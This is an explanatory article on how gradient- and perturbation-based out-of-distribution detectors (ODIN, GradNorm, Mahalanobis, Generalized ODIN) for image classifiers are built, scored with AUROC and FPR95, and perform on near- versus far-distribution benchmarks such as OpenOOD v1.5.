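# How gradient and perturbation detectors perform on near-distribution benchmarks

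## What is a near-distribution test, and how is a detector scored on it?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising when a machine-learning model has received an input outside the range it learned to handle. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign every image to a class from a fixed list. A classifier trained on ImageNet-1K, a standard large collection of labelled photographs, will put any picture into one of 1,000 classes, often with high confidence, even if none of them fits. An OOD detector is an extra check that gives each image a score. An image on the wrong side of a threshold goes to a human or triggers a safe fallback instead of receiving a label.

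One family of detectors uses gradients, the derivatives that measure how much a network's output would change if its weights or the image's pixels changed slightly. Some of these detectors use the size of a gradient as the score. Others use a gradient to make a small change to the image, called an input perturbation, before scoring it. Both kinds often do well on images that look nothing like the training data and poorly on images that resemble it. The significance of this pattern depends on what counts as resemblance in the benchmarks and how the scores are turned into a grade.

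A photograph of a Galápagos fur seal is typical of a near-distribution (near-OOD) test for an ImageNet classifier. The species is not on the classifier's list, but the similar-looking *sea lion* is. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) tested 91 such photographs on a vision transformer, a common type of image network, and the simplest standard detector classified all 91 as familiar. A plain swatch of stripes is typical of a far-distribution (far-OOD) test, because it contains no animal and no outline that could be mistaken for one. Textures, a collection of 5,640 images that each show one of 47 patterns, is full of such swatches.

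### What counts as unfamiliar

An in-distribution (ID) image shows an object from one of the classifier's training classes, but papers define out-of-distribution (OOD) images in two ways. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark that tests some 40 detection methods under one protocol, counts an image as OOD if its correct label is not one of the training classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues count an image as OOD only if no object from any training class appears in it, even in the background. For a classifier trained on ImageNet, which has a class for oranges, a photograph of a flying fox with oranges behind it is OOD under the first definition and ID under the second. The second definition is the proper one because it is fairer to detectors, since a network that responds to the oranges has recognised something it was trained on.

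Zhang and colleagues also formally define OOD for whole distributions. A distribution is OOD relative to the training distribution if, for any δ below 1 and any ε above 0, some region of the space of images and labels holds more than a fraction δ of its probability and less than a fraction ε of the training distribution's. Roughly, almost everything it produces falls where the training distribution has almost no probability. Fur seals and swatches both satisfy this definition equally, because it doesn't include degrees, so the distinction between "near" and "far" tests has to come from somewhere else.

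One candidate is the kind of change involved. A semantic shift changes which classes appear. A covariate shift changes how the images look (their style, source or sharpness) but not the class, so a classifier trained to recognize dogs should still accept a blurry photograph of one. Wildlife photographs of fur seals differ from wildlife photographs of sea lions mainly by a semantic shift. The swatch differs in both ways. Benchmarks have often failed to separate the two. *The Semantic Shift Benchmark* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with a model trained on cats and dogs, for which the "unseen" images might be birds or Gaussian noise (random pixel values). A detector could reject the noise without being able to distinguish a bird from a cat.

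The gradient and perturbation detectors at issue are mostly post-hoc detectors, which compute a score from an already trained classifier and leave its weights alone. The simplest post-hoc detector, and the baseline for the rest, is the maximum softmax probability (MSP). A classifier's last layer produces one number per class, the logit o_c. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

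p_c = exp(o_c) / Σ_k exp(o_k)

MSP is the largest of these probabilities. With three classes, logits of 4, 1 and 0 give an MSP of 0.94, while logits of 2, 1.5 and 1 give 0.51. MSP is meant to detect unfamiliar images by their flatter probabilities, as in the second example. It was the detector that failed to flag any of the fur seals, which networks often classify as sea lions.

### From scores to a grade

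A detector's error rate depends on its threshold, so most papers lead with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which doesn't require one. AUROC is the probability that the detector scores a random ID image as more familiar than a random OOD image, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

For example, three ID images might have MSP scores of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60, and three OOD images might have scores of 0.85, 0.50 and 0.30. Pairing each ID image with each OOD image gives nine pairs, and the detector gets a pair right when the ID image has the higher score.

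| | OOD 0.85 | OOD 0.50 | OOD 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID 0.95 | right | right | right |
| ID 0.80 | wrong | right | right |
| ID 0.60 | wrong | right | right |

Seven of the nine pairs are ranked correctly, so AUROC is 77.8%. Both misranked pairs include the top OOD image, which scored 0.85. If it had scored 0.80, it would have tied with the middle ID image. A tie counts as half a correct pair, so AUROC would rise to 7.5/9, or 83.3%.

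Using a detector in practice requires choosing a threshold, and FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, measures the errors at one particular threshold. Researchers set the threshold so that the detector classifies 95% of one group correctly, then count the share of the other group that it gets wrong. Lower is better. Papers differ on which group they use to set the threshold.

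Bitterwolf and colleagues treat ID images as the positive class. They set the threshold so that 95% of ID images score at or above it, and FPR95 is the share of OOD images that also do. With three ID images, accepting at least 95% means accepting all three, so the threshold is 0.60. One in three OOD images scores at or above that threshold, giving an FPR95 of 33%.

Zhang and colleagues treat OOD images as the positive class. The detector must then catch 95% of the OOD images, which again means all three, so it has to reject every image that scores 0.85 or less. This also rejects two of the three ID images, so FPR95 is 67%, double the earlier figure for the same detector and the same six images.

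Both versions of FPR95 are sensible measures. The ID-positive version is the share of OOD images a detector accepts when it accepts 95% of ID images. The OOD-positive version is the share of ID images it rejects when it rejects 95% of OOD images. An FPR95 from the paper by Bitterwolf and colleagues is therefore not comparable with one computed by the OpenOOD v1.5 definition. Even the two versions of OpenOOD differ, since the original release, *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), counted ID images as positive and v1.5 counts OOD images as positive. AUROC is the same under either convention, because swapping the group labels and reversing the score doesn't change which pairs of ID and OOD images are ranked correctly.

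Zhang and colleagues compute an AUROC for each OOD data set and then average over the data sets in the near or far group, so a small data set counts as much as a large one. Bitterwolf and colleagues average over the classes in their own test set, so their 31 photographs of horse hoof clams carry the same weight as their 176 photographs of the two-toed amphiuma, a salamander.

### The OpenOOD v1.5 benchmarks

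OpenOOD v1.5 has four standard benchmarks. Each is named after the data set that supplies its ID classes and pairs those classes with one group of near-OOD sets and one group of far-OOD sets.

| Benchmark | Main classifier | Near-OOD sets | Far-OOD sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
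| ImageNet-200 | ResNet-18 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |
| ImageNet-1K | ResNet-50 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain very small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and each serves as a near test for the other. Tiny ImageNet, a 200-class reduction of ImageNet, is the second near test for both. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images for the CIFAR-10 benchmark because their content overlaps with CIFAR. The far sets are MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (photographs of house numbers), Textures, and Places365 (scenes), from which they dropped 1,305 overlapping images. They also excluded two older test sets, LSUN-R and TIN-R, because their images contain artefacts so obvious that detecting them is trivial.

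The ImageNet-1K benchmark uses 45,000 images from ImageNet's validation set as its familiar images. ImageNet-200 is a version that takes less compute, with 200 of the classes and the same OOD sets. The far sets include iNaturalist, which has 10,000 photographs from 110 plant species, and OpenImage-O, which has general photographs that human labellers judged to show no ImageNet class. For every benchmark, Zhang and colleagues set aside separate images for tuning a detector's settings, which many earlier papers did not do.

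Some of the results are statistically weaker than others. For the CIFAR and ImageNet-200 benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small convolutional network, three times and report the spread of results. For ImageNet-1K, they used a pretrained ResNet-50 and two pretrained transformers, so each post-hoc detector has only one result per network and no error bar.

### Building SSB-hard and NINCO

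SSB-hard is the difficult ImageNet split of the Semantic Shift Benchmark. In *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) wanted unfamiliar classes that differ from the ImageNet-1K training classes in meaning and little else, so they took them from ImageNet-21K, the much larger collection that contains ImageNet-1K. Both collections take their class names from WordNet, a lexical database that arranges nouns in a tree, where *elephant* sits below *placental*, which sits below *mammal*. Vaze and colleagues removed the 1,000 training classes from a cleaned version of ImageNet-21K with about 11,000 categories, then ranked the rest by their distance from the training classes in the tree.

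For a candidate class u and a training class k, let d(u, k) be the length of the path between them in the tree. The total distance of the candidate is

D(u) = Σ_k d(u, k), summed over all 1,000 training classes.

After sorting the candidates by D, they selected 1,000 semantically close classes as the "Hard" split and 1,000 distant ones as the "Easy" split. They report 50,000 test images in each. The version in OpenOOD v1.5 has 49,000 images in 980 categories, also 50 per category.

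Because the procedure adds up a candidate's distances to every training class, it can rank a class with no close relative among them as harder than a class with a near twin. A candidate that sits 2 steps from one training class and 14 steps from the other 999 has a total of 13,988. A candidate that sits 10 steps from all 1,000 has a total of 10,000, so the procedure ranks it as harder, even though a near twin is what makes the fur seal difficult. *probly* (2026), a paper on uncertainty-aware machine learning that still lists SSB-hard among current test sets, describes the split as holding the classes that are visually and semantically easiest to confuse with the training categories. The construction doesn't guarantee this, because it uses no images and favours classes that are close to ImageNet-1K as a whole.

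Vaze and colleagues used visual evidence for their smaller benchmarks. Each photograph in their bird data set is labeled for 312 attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast, and they graded each unfamiliar species by how many of these attributes it shares with species in the training set. ImageNet has no comparable labels, so the tree has to stand in for visual evidence there.

Bitterwolf and colleagues created NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects) because test sets assembled from class names alone contain many images that do show a training class. They concluded that only manual checking could produce a test set that was both clean and hard. They drew candidate classes from existing collections and the web. Of the 64 classes in NINCO, 35 come from Species, a set of wildlife photographs from the iNaturalist website. Another 7 are dishes from a food data set, and the rest include household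 objects, musical instruments and a few kinds of scene.

They then applied a strict reading of ImageNet's class definitions. Each class has one or more keywords, and a candidate had to fall outside all of them. Sumatran orangutans failed because the ImageNet class lists plain "orangutan" as a keyword, even though its scientific name refers only to the Bornean species. Northern elephant seals passed because they do not count as sea lions, among other reasons because they lack external ears.

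After choosing the classes, the three researchers checked every image instead of hiring labellers. They displayed a network's top five ImageNet predictions beside each image to help them keep the 1,000 classes in mind. They deleted an image if a training-class object was even partly visible, if they could not decide, or if it showed only an animal's tracks or remains. That left 5,879 images.

These checks should leave NINCO with far fewer familiar objects than SSB-hard, but NINCO is not a random sample of unfamiliar classes, because Bitterwolf and colleagues deliberately looked for diverse and challenging ones. An average over NINCO also mixes classes that closely resemble ImageNet classes with others that have no obvious counterpart there. On the vision transformer that accepted all the fur seals, MSP also accepted 81% of the donuts, which networks tend to classify as bagels, but only 7%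 of the gramophones.

### Near by content, near by difficulty

"Near" means different things on CIFAR and ImageNet. For CIFAR, Zhang and colleagues grouped the sets by what the images show. CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet count as near to CIFAR-10 because they also contain photographs of specific objects, while digits, textures and scenes differ from it in both meaning and low-level statistics. This nearness is loose, since their own examples of near-OOD content for CIFAR-10 are bottles and apples, which are not much like the airplanes, birds and trucks in the training set. The strongest link between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 is their origin. Both are subsets of a larger collection, Tiny Images, so there is very little covariate shift between them.

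ImageNet's 1,000 classes cover so much of the visible world that Zhang and colleagues found it hard to say which test sets were near in meaning. They instead sorted the sets by how well existing detectors performed on them, and put the difficult ones, SSB-hard and NINCO, in the near group. They cite the large performance gap between the near and far groups as confirmation that the groups differ in difficulty. The groups do differ, but the gap is partly a result of sorting the sets by detector performance.

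The rule for separating near from far sets affects how a detector is rated. In the first OpenOOD, Yang and colleagues defined near-OOD sets as those with only a semantic shift, and far-OOD sets as those with an obvious covariate shift as well. They therefore placed iNaturalist and OpenImage-O in the near group for ImageNet. A year later both sets were in the far group, so a detector that excelled at rejecting iNaturalist's plants would have counted as good at near-OOD detection in 2022 and good at far-OOD detection in 2023.

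In OpenOOD v1.5, the near and far ImageNet groups also overlap in the source of their photographs. SSB-hard shares its origin with the training data, as the CIFAR pairs do. But more than half of NINCO's classes come from iNaturalist, which also supplied the plants in the far group. Describing the near group as "semantic shift only" and the far group as "semantic plus covariate shift" would therefore be wrong for these sets.

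*A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) defines nearness on ImageNet without using any detector. Its benchmark, ImageNet-X, groups ImageNet labels under shared WordNet parents and splits each group in half, treating one half as in-distribution and the other as OOD. Every OOD class is therefore closely related to some in-distribution classes, and poor scores on the benchmark are not a result of choosing classes for their difficulty.

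The circularity in OpenOOD v1.5 is only partial, though. Sorting by difficulty nearly guarantees that detectors as a group do worse on SSB-hard and NINCO, but it doesn't determine which detector loses most or whether a gradient-based score falls below plain MSP. Comparisons between detectors on the same sets are therefore still informative. The CIFAR sets are grouped by content, which doesn't determine which group will be harder, so any gap between them is a real finding. On the CIFAR-100 benchmark, MSP has an average AUROC of 80.27% on the near sets and 77.76% on the far sets, so the far sets are harder for it even though they are supposed to be easier.

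## How do gradient and perturbation detectors compute their scores?

Deep-learning software computes gradients automatically because training depends on them, and it can still compute them afterward. ODIN, the Mahalanobis detector and Generalized ODIN use pixel gradients to change the image slightly before scoring it. GradNorm uses the size of a weight gradient as the score, without changing the image.

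### ODIN

Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, built ODIN (Out-of-DIstribution detector for Neural networks) by adding a temperature and an input perturbation to MSP. It has four steps:

1. Run the image x through the classifier and divide every logit by a temperature T before taking the softmax: S_c(x; T) = exp(o_c/T) / Σ_k exp(o_k/T).
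2. Find the top class ŷ and compute the gradient of log S_ŷ(x; T) with respect to every pixel value.
3. Move every pixel value by the same small amount ε, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative: x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇_x log S_ŷ(x; T)).
4. Run the changed image x̃ through the classifier and use its top probability, again at temperature T, as the score.

ODIN uses the changed image only for detection, and the classifier still labels the original. ODIN needs two forward passes and one backward pass through the network, according to pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.odin*, while MSP needs one forward pass.

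A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities. At T = 1,000, a typical setting for ODIN, they are all close to 1/C, where C is the number of classes. The tiny differences that remain still rank the images, but not in the same order as MSP. For large T, the expansion by Liang and colleagues gives

log S_ŷ(x; T) ≈ −log C + ((C − 1)/C) · m(x)/T,

where m(x) is the average gap between the top logit and each of the others. C and T are the same for every image, so the ranking depends only on m(x).

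Suppose a classifier with the classes dog, cat and truck gives a photograph of a dog the logits 6, 5 and 0, because dogs look a lot like cats, and gives an unfamiliar image the logits 3, 1 and 1. MSP wrongly ranks the dog below the unfamiliar image, at 0.73 against 0.79, because the dog's second logit is close to its first. A high temperature removes most of this effect. At T = 1,000 the scores are 0.3341 for the dog and 0.3338 for the unfamiliar image, the same order as the average gaps between the top logit and the others, which are 3.5 and 2. Liang and colleagues saw this pattern in a DenseNet, a type of convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10. When an ID and an OOD image had similar average gaps, the logits below the top one tended to be more spread out for the ID image. Raising the temperature to about 100 improved detection, and raising it further made little difference.

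The effect of the perturbation follows from a first-order approximation. Let g_i be the derivative of log S_ŷ with respect to pixel value i. For a small step, the total change is roughly the sum of each derivative times the change in its pixel value. ODIN changes pixel value i by ε · sign(g_i), so

log S_ŷ(x̃; T) ≈ log S_ŷ(x; T) + Σ_i g_i · ε · sign(g_i) = log S_ŷ(x; T) + ε Σ_i |g_i|.

The last sum is the L1 norm of the gradient, so log-confidence rises by about ε times that norm. This is the largest first-order rise possible if no pixel value changes by more than ε. The kind of adversarial attack that inspired ODIN takes a similar step in the opposite direction, to push the network away from the right answer.

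The perturbation raises confidence for OOD images too, so it helps only if it raises confidence more for ID images. Suppose an ID image has a log-confidence of −0.20 and an OOD image has −0.18, so the detector ranks them wrongly. With ε = 0.0014 and gradient norms of 100 and 50, the scores rise to −0.06 and −0.11, which corrects the order. If the norms were swapped, the scores would be −0.13 and −0.04, and the OOD image's lead would grow from 0.02 to 0.09. If the norms were equal, both scores would rise by the same amount and the ranking would still be wrong.

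Liang and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 images tended to have larger gradient norms than most of their OOD images, which came from Tiny ImageNet, two collections of scenes, and random noise. The difference persisted among images with the same softmax score. That comparison matters more because the perturbation has to separate images that the original score could not. This is an empirical finding on those data sets, and the algorithm does not guarantee it on others.

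The approximation also breaks down if ε is too large, and Liang and colleagues found that detection got worse at large values. They tuned ODIN separately for each OOD data set, using 1,000 held-out images from that set to test ten temperatures and 21 values of ε from 0 to 0.004. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.0014 is about a third of the gap between adjacent brightness levels in an ordinary image file with 256 levels.

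The best ε varies a good deal. For a CIFAR-10 DenseNet, *odin pytorch*, a copy of the instructions for ODIN's code, lists a recommended ε of 0.0014 on six of seven OOD sets and 0 on the seventh, which consists of patches cropped from photographs of scenes. When ε is 0, ODIN reduces to temperature scaling. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) reports that the temperature usually accounts for more of the improvement than the perturbation does. A good ODIN result is therefore weak evidence that the pixel gradient is informative, unless the experiment also tests the temperature alone.

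### GradNorm

ODIN's final score is still a softmax probability. Huang, Geng and Li (2021), in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, instead made the size of a gradient the score itself. Taking a gradient requires a quantity to differentiate, and the usual training loss requires the correct label, which a detector doesn't have. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between the uniform distribution u and the classifier's softmax output p:

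D(u ‖ p) = −(1/C) Σ_c log p_c − log C

D is zero if every class has probability 1/C, and it grows as the probabilities become less even. GradNorm computes the gradient of D with respect to the last layer's weights and adds up the absolute values of its entries. Huang and colleagues expected ID images to have larger gradients because classifiers tend to concentrate probability on one class when given an ID image.

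The result simplifies a great deal. The last layer receives a list of features h_1, …, h_m from the rest of the network and computes each logit as o_c = Σ_i W_ic h_i + b_c. At temperature 1, the derivative of D with respect to a logit is

∂D/∂o_c = p_c − 1/C.

The derivative of that logit with respect to the weight W_ic is h_i. By the chain rule, the gradient for that weight is

∂D/∂W_ic = h_i (p_c − 1/C).

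Adding up the absolute values over all features and classes gives

GradNorm(x) = (Σ_i |h_i|) · (Σ_c |p_c − 1/C|).

The first factor in the GradNorm score is the L1 norm of the features, which measures how strongly the image activates the last hidden layer. The second is the L1 distance between the softmax output and the uniform distribution. An ordinary forward pass provides both, so GradNorm doesn't need backpropagation. The score doesn't measure how the network would respond to a change in the image.

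A classifier with four classes shows how the factors combine. The uniform probability is 0.25.

| Image | Softmax output | Distance from uniform | Feature norm | GradNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID | 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.45 + 0.15 + 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.9 | 10 | 9 |
| Near-OOD | 0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.35 + 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.7 | 10 | 7 |
| Far-OOD | 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.15 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.3 | 6 | 1.8 |

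In this invented example, the far-OOD image differs from the ID image in both factors. Its distance from uniform is a third as large and its feature norm is 40% smaller, so its score is a fifth of the ID score. The near-OOD image differs from the ID image only in its softmax output, and by much less than the far-OOD image does. If its feature norm were 13 instead of 10, its score would be 9.1 and GradNorm would rank it as more familiar than the ID image, even though its softmax output is flatter.

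With many classes, the second factor barely changes when the classifier splits its probability among a few of them. If a classifier with 1,000 classes puts all its probability on one class, the distance from uniform is 1.998. If it splits the probability evenly between two classes, the distance is 1.996, whereas MSP falls from 1 to 0.5. An image that could belong to either of two classes therefore gets almost the same value as an unmistakable one, and their ranking depends largely on the feature norm. The second factor drops substantially only if the probability spreads over a sizeable share of the classes.

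Huang and colleagues tested each factor separately on an ImageNet classifier and averaged AUROC over iNaturalist, Textures and two sets of scenes. The feature norm alone scored 74.65%, the distance from uniform scored 81.66%, and their product scored 86.31%. The product also beat both factors on each of the four datasets, so the factors carry partly different information on those images. None of the four datasets is in OpenOOD v1.5's near group.

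The uniform target matters because it makes the factors work together. Huang and colleagues also tried the ordinary cross-entropy loss, treating the predicted class as if it were the correct label. The same algebra then gives a gradient norm of

(Σ_i |h_i|) · 2(1 − p_ŷ).

In this version, high confidence makes the gradient smaller, so the detector has to treat images with small gradients as familiar. But strong features make the gradient larger. In the four-class example, the ID, near-OOD and far-OOD images would have norms of 6, 8 and 7.2, so the far-OOD image would rank as more familiar than the near-OOD one. In the experiments, the scores of ID and OOD images overlapped heavily, and on one of the scene sets FPR95 was 48 percentage points worse than GradNorm's.

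Other tests support the default settings. Gradients from the last layer gave an average AUROC of 86.31%, compared with 81.14% for all the network's weights and 76.41% for its first block of layers. The two-factor formula applies only to the last layer, so variants that use earlier layers compute different scores. The L1 norm did best of the norms tested. Unlike ODIN, the score worked best at a temperature of 1, because a high temperature pushes every softmax output towards uniform and shrinks the second factor towards zero.

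### The Mahalanobis detector with input preprocessing

A perturbation can raise scores other than softmax confidence. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, scored images by how close their features are to those of the training images. They modelled the features of each class as a Gaussian cloud with its own mean μ_c, and estimated one covariance matrix Σ for all the classes. Where f(x) is the feature vector of an image, the score is

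M(x) = max_c −(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c).

The score is minus the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean. Unlike ordinary distance, this distance gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training images' features vary little. An image can be far from every class mean even when the classifier is confident about it, and MSP would miss such an image.

Lee and colleagues then apply the same kind of step as ODIN, x̂ = x + ε · sign(∇_x M(x)), which moves the image's features towards the nearest class mean, and compute M again. To first order, the score rises by ε times the L1 norm of ∇_x M(x). The gradient of a squared distance is proportional to the distance, so, unlike in ODIN, an image far from the training classes can gain a lot just because it is far away. The step helps separate ID from OOD images only if the features of ID images respond strongly enough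 to pixel changes to offset this gain.

The full method repeats the procedure at several layers, with a separate perturbation for each, and adds up the scores using weights from a logistic regression. Lee and colleagues measured each part's contribution on a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, as the OOD set. The basic score had an AUROC of 93.92%. Perturbation alone raised it to 98.30%, combining layers alone raised it to 98.37%, and using both raised it to 99.14%. The perturbation clearly helped there, but SVHN is a far-OOD set.

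### Generalized ODIN

ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector, as first published, relied on OOD images for tuning. A deployed system rarely has samples of the unfamiliar images it will meet, and settings that suit one kind of image may not suit another. *Generalized ODIN* (Hsu, Shen and colleagues, 2020) removed that requirement by changing the classifier and the method for choosing ε.

They started from a probability identity. Let d_in be the event that an image comes from the training distribution. A classifier's output is in effect a probability conditional on that event:

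p(y | d_in, x) = p(y, d_in | x) / p(d_in | x)

A classifier's reported probability for a class is the joint probability that the image belongs to that class and is in-distribution, divided by the probability that it is in-distribution. If these are 0.09 and 0.1 for the top class, the classifier reports 0.9, which is high even though the image is probably out-of-distribution. Hsu and colleagues therefore gave the classifier a last layer that computes each logit as a quotient, o_c = h_c(x)/g(x), and used the largest h_c, or g, as the detection score instead of the final probability.

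h_c measures how well the image matches class c. Hsu and colleagues tried an inner product, a negative squared distance and a cosine similarity. The divisor g is a single number between 0 and 1 for each image, so it works like a per-image temperature. In training, the network can increase a correct logit by raising h_c or lowering g. Hsu and colleagues expected it to rely on a low g where h_c is hard to raise, which would leave both numbers small for unfamiliar images. But the training data contain no OOD images, so h_c and g need not behave like the two probabilities in the identity. For a CIFAR-100 classifier, the inner-product version worked poorly until they added heavy regularisation.

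This design requires training a new classifier, so Generalized ODIN is not a post-hoc detector. The new layer can also reduce accuracy slightly. A DenseNet's accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 77.0% to 75.9% with the cosine version.

The perturbation has the same form as ODIN's, but with the new score S in place of log-confidence. Hsu and colleagues chose its size by trying six values from 0.0025 to 0.08 on held-out ID images and keeping the one that gave the highest total score:

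ε* = argmax_ε Σ S(x̂), summed over the ID validation images.

Choosing ε by how much it raises ID scores avoids tuning on the test sets, but the ID gain is only a proxy for separation, which depends on the difference between the ID gain and the OOD gain. The rule would pick the same ε even if OOD scores rose just as much. Hsu and colleagues argue that a step large enough to raise ID scores a lot should also separate them from OOD scores, because Liang and colleagues observed that ID scores tend to rise more.

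### Which OpenOOD entries perturb the image?

OpenOOD v1.5 includes ODIN, MDS, MDSEns and G-ODIN. MDS is the Mahalanobis detector applied to the features just before the last layer, MDSEns combines several layers, and G-ODIN is Generalized ODIN. You can't tell from an entry's name whether it includes the perturbation from the original paper. Zhang and colleagues mention input preprocessing when they describe ODIN, but not when they describe the other three. They describe MDS and MDSEns in terms of Gaussian fits and distances, and G-ODIN in terms of its quotient and decomposed confidence.

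OpenOOD describes each method in one sentence, so a description may omit a step that the code performs. Of the entries that come from perturbation papers, only ODIN has a description that confirms a perturbation. A poor result for MDS, MDSEns or G-ODIN could come from the distance model or the retrained classifier, so it isn't by itself evidence against perturbing images. Neither the original GradNorm method nor its OpenOOD description includes a perturbation.

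Other software shows why the labels are unreliable. The ODIN function in the Python library `detectors` has a default ε of 0, so it uses temperature scaling alone unless the user changes the setting. The library `pytorch-ood` separates the two versions of the Mahalanobis detector and calls the one with a perturbation `MahalanobisODIN` (*Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.mahalanobis*).

A detector's scores also depend on its settings. For the OpenOOD v1.5 results, Zhang and colleagues chose the settings for post-hoc detectors that gave the highest AUROC on ID and OOD images set aside for tuning. The project's public code, OpenOOD (2022), can automate this choice, but the option is off by default, so two people can run the same detector with different perturbation sizes.

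### The condition for a correct ranking

AUROC is the fraction of ID–OOD pairs that a detector ranks correctly, so each score formula implies a condition that a pair must meet for that to happen. For the perturbation methods, this condition is a first-order approximation that holds when ε is small.

| Detector | Quantity that must be larger for the ID image |
|---|---|
| ODIN at high temperature | Average logit gap + ε × L1 norm of that gap's pixel gradient |
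| GradNorm | Feature norm × distance of the softmax output from uniform |
| Mahalanobis with preprocessing, one layer | −(squared distance to the nearest class mean) + ε × L1 norm of that distance's pixel gradient |
| Generalized ODIN, using h | Largest h_c + ε × L1 norm of its pixel gradient |

The first term in each of the three sums is the score without a perturbation. It can rank most pairs of ID and OOD images correctly even if the gradient is useless, so a high AUROC for the whole detector doesn't show that the gradient helped. The perturbation improves AUROC only if it corrects more pairs than it newly misranks. To correct a pair, the gradient norm must be larger for the ID image than for the OOD image, by enough to reverse their order at the chosen ε.

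GradNorm's condition is a product, so a high value of one factor can offset a low value of the other. An ID image with a flatter softmax output than an OOD image can still score higher if its features are sufficiently stronger. But an OOD image with strong features can also outrank an ID image that the classifier is more confident about.

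## How much worse do these detectors do on near-distribution tests?

GradNorm's first published results were strong. Huang and colleagues tested it on a ResNetv2-101, a large convolutional network trained on ImageNet-1K, with four sets of unfamiliar images: iNaturalist's plants, Textures, and two collections of scenes, SUN and Places. Its FPR95, the share of unfamiliar images accepted at a threshold that keeps 95% of the familiar ones, averaged 54.70%. That was 16.33 points lower than the 71% for the best earlier method in the comparison, the energy score, which is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits. ODIN accepted 73% and MSP 77%.

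GradNorm's advantage was smaller on a DenseNet-121. Its FPR95 was 10.29 points lower than the energy score's, but their AUROCs were almost equal (88.07% and 87.30%), and the energy score had the higher AUROC on Places. The experiment also included no near-OOD set.

### The ImageNet benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues later ran GradNorm and ODIN on near and far sets under the same protocol as their competitors. Their ImageNet results include several detectors that don't use gradients:

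- MaxLogit uses the largest logit as the score, without a softmax.
- KNN uses the distance from an image's features to those of the nearest training images.
- ViM combines the energy score with the size of the part of the feature vector that lies outside the main directions of variation in the training data.
- ASH sets most of the features to zero, rescales the rest and then computes the energy score.

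The table gives AUROC in percent. The drop is the far score minus the near score, in points.

| Detector | ImageNet-1K near | far | drop | ImageNet-200 near | far | drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.02 | 85.23 | 9.2 | 83.34 | 90.13 | 6.8 |
| MaxLogit | 76.46 | 89.57 | 13.1 | 82.90 | 91.11 | 8.2 |
| Energy | 75.89 | 89.47 | 13.6 | 82.50 | 90.86 | 8.4 |
| ODIN | 74.75 | 89.47 | 14.7 | 80.27 | 91.71 | 11.4 |
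| GradNorm | 72.96 | 90.25 | 17.3 | 72.75 | 84.26 | 11.5 |
| KNN | 71.10 | 90.18 | 19.1 | 81.57 | 93.16 | 11.6 |
| ViM | 72.08 | 92.68 | 20.6 | 78.68 | 91.26 | 12.6 |
| ASH | 78.17 | 95.74 | 17.6 | 82.38 | 93.90 | 11.5 |
| MDS | 55.44 | 74.25 | 18.8 | 61.93 | 74.72 | 12.8 |
| MDSEns | 49.67 | 67.52 | 17.9 | 54.32 | 69.27 | 15.0 |
| G-ODIN | 70.77 | 85.51 | 14.7 | 77.28 | 92.33 | 15.1 |

On ImageNet-1K, GradNorm and ODIN both do better than the MSP baseline on the far sets and worse on the near sets. GradNorm is 5.0 points better on the far sets and 3.1 points worse on the near sets, while ODIN is 4.2 points better and 1.3 points worse.

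This reversal is also common among other kinds of detector. In the ImageNet-1K results, 14 of the 19 post-hoc detectors beat MSP on the far sets, but eight of those 14, including KNN, ViM and the energy score, do worse than MSP on the near sets. The other six, including ASH and MaxLogit, beat MSP on both. GradNorm ranks sixth on the far sets but thirteenth on the near sets, and ViM drops from third to fourteenth.

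GradNorm's drop is the eighth largest of the 19 and ODIN's is the eleventh, so drops of this size aren't peculiar to gradient methods either. A detector with a large drop can still do well on near-OOD data. ASH loses slightly more than GradNorm but has the best near score of any post-hoc detector there. For a given near score, a higher far score means a larger drop. GradNorm drops 8.1 points more than MSP, and 5.0 of those points come from its higher far score. For ODIN, the far score accounts for 4.2 of the 5.5 extra points. Comparing these methods with MSP on the near sets is therefore a better test than the size of their drop.

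The other entries from perturbation papers may not actually perturb the image, and they do no better on the near sets. MDSEns is at chance on ImageNet-1K, and MDS is only slightly above it. Both are also far behind MSP on the far sets, so their weakness on this network is not limited to near-OOD images. G-ODIN roughly matches MSP on the far sets but trails it by 5.3 points on the near sets. Its retrained classifier is also 1.3 points less accurate.

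On ImageNet-200, ODIN again beats MSP on the far sets (by 1.6 points) and loses to it on the near sets (by 3.1). GradNorm now loses to MSP on both, by 5.9 points on the far sets and 10.6 on the near sets. It no longer shows its much-cited strength on far-OOD images, even though the OOD images are the same as before. The classifier is now a smaller network with a fifth as many classes.

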